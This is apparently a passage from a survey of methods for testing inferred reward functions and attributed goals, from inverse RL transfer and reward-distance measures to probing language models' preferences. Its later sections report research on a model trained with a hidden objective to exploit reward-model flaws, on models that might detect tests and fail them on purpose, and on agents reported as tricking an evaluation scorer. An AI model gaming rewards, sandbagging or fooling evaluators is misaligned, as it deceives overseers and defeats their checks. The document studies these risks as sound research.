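| Trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Trained on AIRL's reward for states | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Trained on AIRL's reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Trained on GAN-GCL's reward for states | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Copied from the old environment with GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, training on the state-only reward closed 98% of the performance gap between the copied policy and the policy trained on the true reward. For the ant, it closed about half. The new ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait no expert had demonstrated.

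The order was different when the environment did not change. On a standard running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, while GAIL scored 1,643. A tester who looked only at results like these would have rejected the state-only version, even though it was the one that transferred.

### Why leave out the actions?

Fu and colleagues support the restriction with two theorems. The first applies when the true reward depends only on the state and chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. Under these conditions, any state-only reward that explains the expert's policy equals the true one plus a constant, and so gives the right policy under all dynamics. According to the second theorem, a reward must be state-only to give the right policy under all dynamics.

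The argument works when each action has only one possible outcome in a given state. Suppose one action leads from state s to X and another to Y. If the inferred reward contained a bonus from a hidden potential that differed between X and Y, the bonus would depend on the action and could not be written as a reward for being in s. X and Y must therefore have the same potential, and the chains of links extend this equality to every state.

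Inferring a goal from behaviour can fail when outcomes are random. In an environment from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the agent lands in the bad state 75% of the time whatever it does, so its choices can't show which state it wants. This happens even though both possible goals depend only on the state and the states are linked, since each can lead to both.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also find the condition too weak, and replace it with

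rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where P holds the transition probabilities averaged over the expert's choices. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then show that large random transition matrices almost always satisfy it, and conclude that AIRL's framework is not to blame for poor transfer. However, the two-state environment satisfies the new condition as well. The rows of P − I are (−0.75, 0.75) and (0.25, −0.25), so its rank is 1, as required. Averaging over the expert's choices hides whether those choices made any difference.

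The restriction also has to match what the agent actually cares about. A state-only reward can't represent an employee who enjoys pressing the left button or a driver who dislikes turning across traffic.

### A low score can have several causes

Other researchers found that AIRL transferred poorly, often when they ran it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for randomness. Zhang and colleagues argue that this bonus leaves a trace of the expert's policy in the inferred reward. They recommend inferring the reward with a different algorithm, PPO, and training the new policy with SAC. They report that, across three maze transfers and two ant transfers, policies trained this way performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward. Using PPO for both steps gave worse results, even though the reward was inferred in the same way.

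The result also depends on how long the new policy is trained. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a point to reach a goal from starting positions that the demonstrations did not cover. Its average squared distance from the goal was 0.53 after 5 million steps of training on AIRL's reward and 0.08 after 15 million. The reward was highest near the goal, but it was hard to learn from because it was high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. The new policy had little to guide it until it happened to reach one of those paths.

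Szot and colleagues also compared their method with plain behavioural cloning, which Fu and colleagues had not done. A robot arm had to reach a point in space. The 100 demonstrations covered goals inside a cube with 20 cm sides, and the test goals came from larger cubes. Their method, BC-IRL, adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it matches the expert's actions.

| Side of the test cube | Goals outside the demonstrated cube | Cloned policy | New policy, AIRL reward | New policy, BC-IRL reward |
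|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 49% | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| 40 cm | 88% | 56% | 94% | 100% |
| 55 cm | 95% | 35% | 34% | 76% |

Policies retrained with AIRL's reward did far better than the cloned policy for moderately unfamiliar goals but no better for the most distant ones. Inferring a reward therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage over copying, and how well the reward works in new settings depends on the method used to infer it. The comparison is also uneven, because only the retrained policies could practise in the new setting. It arguably shows that a reward makes such practice possible.

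Another source of error is the choice among rewards that fit equally well. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a modeller has to fix a normalisation, such as setting the average reward in every state to zero, before the reward in the new environment is defined. The usual approach is then to infer the reward, freeze it and work out the new policy, so any error in the inferred reward carries over to the policy. Hao and colleagues solve both stages together, which removes the effect of small first-stage errors to a first approximation, and experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with their theory. But neither approach corrects a wrong normalisation, because both aim at the same normalised reward.

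Passing the test shows only that a method recovered enough of one reward for one kind of change, using one learning algorithm and an expert whose decision model the experimenter knew. The experimenter may also have tried only a few changes. Villin and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds for any dynamics, but it requires demonstrations from several environments. Nobody can carry out step 4 for a real commuter, because the scoring requires her true reward, which is unknown.

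### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Training a policy for every inferred reward is slow, and a bad result may come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed comparing the rewards directly. Its measure, EPIC, removes potential shaping, ignores differences of scale and then checks how closely the two rewards agree.

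Suppose a cleaning robot can be on the floor or on its charging dock, and each minute it can move to either place or stay put. Its true reward is 1 for every minute that ends on the dock. A modeller who has only watched it drive from the floor to the dock infers a reward of 1 for making that move and 0 for everything else. To remove the shaping, EPIC replaces the reward for a move from s to s′ with

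C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γ · m(s′) − m(s) − γ · M

where m(s) is the average reward for a move out of s, and M is the average of m over all states. (The full formula also averages over actions, but here an action is just a choice of destination.) With γ at 0.9 and equal weight on both places, the calculation gives:

| Move | True reward | Shaped | Inferred | True, adjusted | Shaped, adjusted | Inferred, adjusted |
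|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor to floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| Floor to dock | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Dock to floor | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| Dock to dock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

The "shaped" reward is the true one with a potential of 10 on the dock. It looks very different, but after the adjustment it is identical. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the adjusted columns, which ignores scale, and converts it to a distance:

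distance = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The shaped reward is at distance 0 from the true reward. The inferred reward has a correlation of only 0.10 with the true reward, so its distance is 0.67. The large distance is justified, because a robot trained on the inferred reward would keep leaving the dock in order to drive back to it. Starting from the floor, it would earn about 5.3 in true reward, while a robot that stayed on the dock would earn 10.

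The averages m and M cause problems in larger worlds because they include moves between any two states. A driving model would have to assign a value to jumping from one city to another in a second. No training data cover such a jump, so the learned value is arbitrary, but it still affects the distance. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) introduced DARD, a measure that uses a model of the dynamics to choose the next states, so it mostly averages over moves that could happen. The tester therefore has to know the dynamics.

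Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) went further in *STARC*. Their family of measures removes every difference that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, including S′-redistribution, which EPIC leaves in. Skalse and Abate took their scale from 0 to 1 from this family. Suppose policy B does at least as well as policy A by the inferred reward. Then, by the true reward, B can fall short of A by at most

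U · d · (best possible return − worst possible return)

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance means that some such pair of policies really does have a large shortfall. EPIC has a regret bound of its own, but it includes a factor for how much more often a policy makes some moves than the tester's comparison does, and this factor can be huge.

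The two reward functions for the robot on the slippery grid show how the measures differ. On the slippery floor, they rank all policies the same way, so their STARC distance is 0. On the dry floor, they rank policies in opposite orders, so the distance is 1. EPIC with equal weight on the eight possible moves gives about 0.46 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the floor. The STARC distance is more trustworthy, but only for the dynamics and discount used to compute it.

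All three measures compare an inferred reward with the true one, so they have the same limitation as step 4 above. If two teams each inferred a reward from the same real commuter, they could measure the distance between their answers. A distance of zero would show that they agreed, but both might have wrongly assumed that she knew about every road closure. These measures can test methods of inference, but they can't confirm what a particular person or animal wants.

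### When a small error leads to a large regret

Training a policy on an inferred reward steers it toward whatever scores highest under that reward, which may be rare in the test data. So the policy can end up in new situations even if the environment stays the same. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) examined the consequences in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

Suppose a delivery robot's test data contain many routes. One runs along a railway line and has a true reward of 0, and all the others have a true reward of 1. The railway route makes up 1 in 1,000 of the recorded trips. The learned reward is exactly right for every other route but gives the railway route a 2. Its average error on the test data is only 2 × 0.001 = 0.002. But a policy that maximises the learned reward takes the railway route every time, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

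An average error below 0.001 would have prevented this, because the error on the railway route would have been less than 1 and the route would still have looked worse than the others. Fluri and colleagues prove that, in general, a small enough error guarantees low regret if the data cover every possibility. They also prove that for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward with that error leads to high regret. How small the error must be depends on the rarest thing the policy could do. For a system that writes text, any particular paragraph is so rare that no feasible test could reach the required accuracy.

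Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising the new policy for straying from a reference policy, such as the behaviour in the data. The best policy is then

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(R̂(a) / λ)

where R̂ is the learned reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ at 0.2, the robot takes the railway 13% of the time instead of always. But if the learned reward for the railway were 2.38 instead of 2, the share would rise to a half, and the average error would still be only 0.0024. Fluri and colleagues show that penalties of this kind don't restore the guarantee in general.

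### Does an accurate reward model give good results?

Companies that train language models face this problem. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the choice. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs.

Suppose a reward model has one flaw, which is that it gives a very high score to answers with a certain odd feature, and 1 answer in 100 has this feature. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw can't lower the model's accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. If somebody now generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one has the feature is

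1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

and that answer wins. The more answers the system searches through, the more the flaw matters, while the accuracy stays the same.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained language models against many reward models and found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained against it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models of quite different quality. How well accuracy predicted quality also depended on how they built the test pairs, so the weak relation may be partly due to the tests people use.

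Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder test on which reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on its predecessor. Their scores correlated strongly with results when a system generated several answers and kept the best. The scores predicted results after full training less reliably, because it also mattered there whether the reward model and the language model had the same origin. A better held-out test can therefore help in choosing a reward model, at least for mild optimisation such as picking the best of several answers.

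Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be very slow to learn from, if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the language model tends to write. A less accurate reward model with more spread-out scores can then produce a better language model in the same time. This failure differs from the railway example because the goal is right and only the training is slow, but it is another reason why accuracy on held-out pairs isn't enough to predict how well a reward will work.

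### Asking the agent chosen questions

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, proposed questioning the agent itself, which none of the methods above involves. In their test, a person asks an agent as few questions as possible to find out whether its values match hers.

Suppose a traveller values her time at 50p a minute and wants to know whether a booking assistant will choose as she would.

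| Trip | Cheap option | Middle option | Fast option | She prefers the middle option at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Bus, 60 min, £4 | Train, 30 min, £10 | Taxi, 20 min, £20 | 20p to £1 a minute |
| Long | Coach, 90 min, £10 | Train, 60 min, £22 | Plane, 40 min, £38 | 40p to 80p a minute |

She only needs to ask the assistant two questions. If it prefers the train to the coach, it values a minute at more than 40p. If it prefers the train to the plane, it values a minute at less than 80p. Any assistant whose value is in that range will also take the train on the short trip, so she doesn't need to ask about buses and taxis. Brown and colleagues find such minimal tests for rewards with many features by discarding questions whose answers follow from the rest.

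The guarantee is exact only if the agent acts rationally on its reward, the reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the tester's, and the tester has the right kind of access, such as to the agent's reward weights or its preferences between whole courses of action. Under further conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. If the tester can only see which single action the agent picks in a few chosen situations, the test is only a heuristic, and some misaligned agents will pass.

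The condition about shared features is the hardest to check. If the assistant also cared about earning commission from hotels, it would still pass both questions, because none of the six options pays any, but it would then book the wrong hotel.

This scheme doesn't require anyone to know the agent's true reward, because it uses only the tester's own values and the agent's answers. The same method could also test an inferred goal. If a modeller has inferred that a person values time at 50p a minute, she can build the test from that figure and give it to him. Under the same conditions, a pass would show that his goal and the inferred one lead to the same choices across the environments covered.

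### Carrying a reward over to new objects

A reward function may also give no sensible value to an object that was absent from its training data. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that watches somebody pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot may learn a reward for packing paintbrushes, which doesn't help when the next class needs modelling clay.

GIFT uses a language model to put the person's intent into words. The model receives descriptions of the demonstrations, along with examples of what a simple controller would have done in the same scenes, and summarizes the difference in a phrase such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters a new object, the language model labels the object as relevant or irrelevant to that intent. The robot then applies its learned reward unchanged, treating a relevant object as the corresponding object from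 training, so that clay counts as a paintbrush, and an irrelevant one as a distraction.

Amin and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm on four tasks, such as keeping drinks away from electronics and putting valuables in a drawer, with more than 50 objects divided between training and testing. They generated 250 pairs of movements for each scene and counted how often the inferred reward function agreed with one they had written to stand in for a person's preferences. They compared GIFT with methods that matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by using a language model that had not been given an intent. GIFT did best on all four tasks, beating the next best method by about 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on the two harder ones.

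The errors show why. Matching by description confused a toothbrush with a paintbrush, and a paper ring with a diamond one. Amin and colleagues gave the baselines the similarity threshold that worked best on the test data, but this only exchanged one kind of mistake for another. The language model without an intent often left out objects that mattered, because it had no information about which grouping the person had in mind. In versions of two of the tasks run on a physical arm, GIFT favoured the clay and a phone over the distractions.

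GIFT's success depends on the inferred intent, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may describe it too broadly or too narrowly, and that the system doesn't yet abstain when its confidence is low. They also prove that replacing a new object with a familiar one adds little error if the two are similar enough given the intent. But the language model judges similarity only as yes or no. If it wrongly classifies two objects as similar, the theorem's assumption that similar objects should get similar rewards is false, and the error bound doesn't apply. The experiments changed the objects and their layout but not the dynamics, so they don't show how well GIFT would work with a damaged arm.

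The last row of the table refers to the test that Amin and colleagues used, since GIFT itself is a way of transferring rewards.

| Scheme | Needs the true reward? | Needs access to the agent? | Which shifts does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new policy | Yes, to score it | Recorded behaviour | The changed environments that the tester tries |
| EPIC | Yes | No | Many dynamics, but with a bound that may be too loose to use |
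| DARD | Yes | No | Dynamics that the tester can model |
| STARC | Yes | No | Any change of policy under one known set of dynamics and one discount |
| Held-out accuracy of a reward model | No, but needs people's judgements | No | None beyond the source of the test pairs |
| Value Alignment Verification | No, but needs the tester's values or an attributed reward | Yes, it must answer questions or reveal its reward | Environments that the questions cover, if the features are shared |
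| Choosing between pairs of movements (GIFT) | Yes, in simulation | Demonstrations | New objects and layouts, with the same dynamics |

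## How can a goal attributed to a language model be tested?

In most of those tests, somebody could compare the inferred reward with the true one, or at least with their own values. With a language model, people usually have to start from its behaviour. Its developers trained it to predict text and then to write answers that people or reward models prefer, but we can't tell from either kind of training what the model wants, if it wants anything.

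Suppose a travel firm says that its booking assistant, which runs on a language model, wants to save customers money. Its evidence is 1,000 bookings in which the assistant nearly always chose the cheapest fare. The firm could check the claim against another 1,000 bookings from the same month. It could describe the same trips in different words, or have the assistant advise a customer instead of booking. It could also change the fares so that a different airline is cheapest. Each test differs more from the original bookings than the one before. If the same airline had always been cheapest until the fares were changed, a preference for that airline would explain success on every test except the last.

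### Scoring a goal by how well it fits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in saying a system has a goal when this helps us predict its behaviour. The paper uses this view to define a numerical measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG).

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To score the hypothesis that it wants cheese, they find the softmax policy with that goal that best predicts its moves. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the best β is about 0.69, which also gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. They then compare the average log probability of this prediction with that of a coin toss:

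MEG = (0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2) − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The "maximum entropy" in the name refers to the softmax policy, the most random policy that earns a given amount of cheese. Using this policy therefore requires no assumptions about the mouse except what it wants and how successful it is.

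The score is zero for any goal the agent can't affect. Goals that are easy to reach by accident also score lower. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target in a small grid world from one square to four, the best policy's score for that target fell because more policies did well on it.

The score depends heavily on which situations the tester samples. If every recorded press at the office drinks machine comes before the technician swaps the drinks, wanting tea and liking the left button both score 0.693 − 0.582 = 0.111. If the employee wants tea and half of the presses come after the swap, wanting tea still scores 0.111, but liking the left button scores zero. If only 1 press in 100 comes after the swap, liking the left button scores 0.106, a difference the tester would barely notice. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that interventions might separate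 true goals from ones that just happen to fit, but they leave this to later work.

With a language model, the tester also has to choose which outcomes the goal could be about. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model's goals over its own text would tell us little. The travel firm would do better to score the assistant's goals over the effects of its text, such as how much each customer pays.

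### Utilities from thousands of small choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and told the models to answer only A or B. Because some models favour one letter when they have no clear preference, the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

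They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%.

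Numbers like these can describe a model's choices only if the choices are reasonably consistent. If a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no set of numbers can fit all three preferences. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models fewer than 1% of triples formed one. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better in larger models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome. Their fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case.

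This is strong evidence about how the models answer such questions, but the held-out pairs come from the same source as the pairs used for fitting. Mazeika and colleagues therefore offer other evidence. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. The utilities of the steps in 20 short stories also looked more as if the models valued each step for what it led to. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This last result is the closest to the travel firm's test of asking for advice, though it still measures only stated choices.

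The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects to treating this consistency as a discovery. It argues that models are trained and fine-tuned according to the axioms of rational choice, so it should not be surprising that they behave according to utility theory. Even if that is right, a preference that came from training could still guide what a model does. We would need to test whether the preference persists when the question changes.

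### Does the preference survive a new task?

Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each stayed very similar across these changes, but none of the changes gave the models a different reason for choosing.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task during which five models made choices. They told the models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and had them make the same kinds of choice as part of that work. With 50 outcomes, the models ranked the categories of outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. That change would turn a rate of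 ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one.

The models also compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "vibes" and life expectancy. Their choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons between two writing tasks. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least affected and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

The original attribution could still be right, because a model might prefer one outcome and still give the answer that suits a Reddit post, just as a speechwriter can keep his own opinions while writing for somebody else. But the question without a writing task is also a particular setting, and Trhlik and colleagues found that it produced a distinct set of answers, not an average of the others. Anyone who calls those answers the model's real preferences needs a further reason for choosing them. A goal model could include the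 writing task as a factor in the choice, but it would then have to predict the effect of a new writing task.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. One version offered an outcome that the model had ranked highly, and the other offered one it had ranked low. Three language models then judged which piece was better, given the task but not the outcome on offer.

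| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome if the entry wins | Low-ranked outcome if it wins | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome if the entry wins | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

Across the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, the preferred outcome never clearly improved the work, whereas the appeal for effort clearly improved it in 25. The models could therefore have written better than they did, and the judges could detect the improvement.

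The result doesn't show whether the models believed what the prompt said about the sponsor. A goal predicts effort only together with a belief that the effort will help. A commuter who prefers the ring road to the village won't drive better because a stranger promises to improve the ring road if she does, unless she believes him. The harmful outcomes did make the work worse, so the models weren't just ignoring what the prompt said. But the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and a habit of not helping with such causes could also have made the work worse.

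*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' statements with their choices more directly. A model first says which of two principles it favours, then chooses between options in a concrete scenario, where each option follows one of the principles without naming it. Zhou and Ackerman also report a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

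### Unwilling, or unable?

If the travel firm's assistant misses the cheapest fare, it may not care about the price, or it may be bad at comparing fares. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

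To find the score in the denominator, they test each ability separately and simulate how well a model with those abilities would do if it used them fully. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Measurements of a block vary around its true height with a standard deviation of 10%, but the model can measure as often as it likes. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall, so that a random tower averages 16 cm. If the model's ability to measure would let it average 17.8 cm, but its towers average only 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 16) / (17.8 − 16) = 0.56.

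A model with poor abilities can therefore get a perfect score by using them fully. In a task that combined planning with building, no model produced perfect solutions, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly. GPT-4o was excellent at building when that was its only task but no better than the others at the combined task, so it scored lower.

When the whole task was to estimate the height of one block, the models measured it many times. When they needed the heights for something else, all of them took significantly fewer measurements. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built the wrong towers without doing so. Everitt and colleagues checked that longer conversations didn't explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't close the gap.

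The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that the score reflects the model as well as the task. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current models.

Everitt and colleagues measured only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A low score could mean that the model's goal of building towers is weak, or that it has a competing goal, such as finishing quickly or keeping its answers short. To find out which, a tester could reduce the effort needed for extra measurements or make the competing goal easier to satisfy.

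### A maze and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a smaller claim, that a model told to reach a square in a maze is trying to get there. The study used GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released for anyone to download. The model received the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to narrow corridors. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls.

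The researchers then changed each maze in four ways that kept it equally difficult: reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing its rows and columns, or swapping the start with the target. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, which counts against explanations such as a habit of moving down and to the right. But an agent that wanted only to reach the target and one that also liked collecting things on the way would both pass this test, because the mazes contained nothing to collect.

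Another set of mazes contained a key.

| Maze | Runs that reached the target | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| The key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | |

In the maze with a key but no door, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves took it towards the key. But about 97% of its moves were optimal, so only about one move in 50 was a detour towards the key, and some of those detours would probably have happened by chance. When two paths were equally short, a model unaffected by the key might still have picked it up about half the time, unless it already favoured that side of the maze. The results suggest a real but modest attraction to keys.

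Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model detoured to a key it couldn't use because it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and the instruction to reach the target doesn't always override this association. The prompt also explained what keys and doors do, which may have led the model to treat the key as necessary. A tester could separate these explanations by telling the model that the maze has no doors, or by replacing the key with an equally useless object that rarely matters in games. Under either explanation, the hypothesis that the model wants to reach the target would have predicted nearly every move in the ordinary mazes but missed the detours in the mazes with a useless key.

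### Looking for the goal inside the network

Bellot and colleagues showed that an observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its behaviour without knowing its beliefs. Arghal and colleagues tried to read those beliefs from the model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict from the activations what was in each square of the maze.

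The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and 75.7% in the maze size where it did best. Its best estimates of the model's and target's positions were off by less than two squares on average, but it was much worse at finding walls. A simpler, linear probe identified only 39.1% of the squares correctly in the mazes where the first probe did best.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map the probe had recovered. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right if the recovered map had been accurate. A record of behaviour alone can't provide this kind of evidence. If the model's internal map has a wall in the wrong place, the model may move into a dead end even though its goal is still to reach the target.

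That 57.9% probably overstates how many mistakes came from false beliefs. In an open maze, two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so an inaccurate map will often make a bad move look good by chance. The figure was 88.4% in mazes with few walls but 37.4% in the narrowest ones, where there is usually one right move. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe having to choose a single position for the target, which the model seems to represent as a blurred area.

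A second probe tested for plans. Before the model began reasoning in words, the probe correctly predicted the model's next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, the probe's accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, but it was worse at predicting a long sequence. The map was also harder to recover. The model may discard some information about the map and later moves once it has chosen its next move.

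Finding that the network represents the target's position doesn't show that reaching the target is the model's goal. A model asked only to describe the maze would also need to represent where the target was. Similarly, Mazeika and colleagues' probes could predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's activations, and did so better in larger models, but the probes might be detecting the answer the model is about to give to a question about preferences.

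To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to change that representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues replaced a model's activations with ones from a maze where the model or the target was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. Although the probes could read the information there, the tests didn't show that the model's choices depended on it at that point.

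### Giving a model a known goal

An attributed goal is easier to check when researchers have deliberately trained the model to have it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents describing about fifty flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of those flaws, so that its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models.

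Four teams who knew nothing about this training tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three identified the objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining features inside the network. The fourth could question the model but had no access to its network or training data, and it did not identify the objective.

A model's goal can differ from what researchers trained it to do. Agents rewarded for collecting coins in CoinRun, for example, learned to run right. Marks and colleagues therefore included a few reward-model flaws in the documents that they never trained the model to exploit. The model exploited these as well. Its trained habits alone would not have predicted this, but it followed from the goal of pleasing reward models and what the documents said reward models rate highly.

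The study shows that a correctly attributed goal can predict behaviour in cases outside the training data. It doesn't measure how often auditors would identify a goal that nobody intended, since the training data might then contain no documents that state the goal explicitly.

Mazeika and colleagues trained a known set of preferences into Llama-3.1-8B. They had a language model imitate a panel of citizens, then trained Llama to make the same choices as the panel. Its agreement with the panel on held-out pairs rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But on open-ended questions, it named its own highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before the training. Because agreement rose without the model becoming more likely to act on its preferences, agreement would have been a poor measure of whether the new values had become a goal.

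### When the model can tell that it is a test

All these tests depend on the model behaving in them as it would elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with bad goals might behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, if doing so served those goals.

Suppose the travel firm gives its assistant 1,000 test bookings, and the assistant picks the cheapest fare every time. If the tests are independent, the firm can be 95% confident that the assistant would pick a more expensive fare in less than 0.3% of such tests. But if the assistant can tell tests from real bookings, perhaps because the test customers all have the same address, the firm can't infer from the tests what it does for real customers. The firm would have to make its tests look like real bookings, or check real bookings afterwards.

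Deliberate failure could also distort measures that separate willingness from ability. In the blocks example, the model's towers averaged 17 cm when it could have averaged 17.8 cm. If it had measured carelessly on purpose when the researchers tested its measuring skill alone, they might have concluded that 17 cm was the best it could do. Its goal-directedness score would then have been 1 instead of 0.56. Models in Zhou and Ackerman's study lowered the quality of their work without refusing to do it when success would have funded something harmful.

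Agents built by OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face, and just over six weeks later investigators for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), describes the agents as working to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats. Greenblatt attributed this goal to the agents after the fact. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, one question METR wants such investigations to settle is whether an agent would have done worse under different circumstances.

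### Could similarity to the training data explain it all?

Some people think that attributing goals to a language model adds nothing to predictions of its behaviour. The model learns to continue text in ways that resemble its training data, so a good measure of that resemblance might predict its behaviour as well as any goal would. Trhlik and colleagues give one reason to take this view seriously. Models learn from Reddit, newspapers and many other sources whose authors have different values, so they may not have a single point of view.

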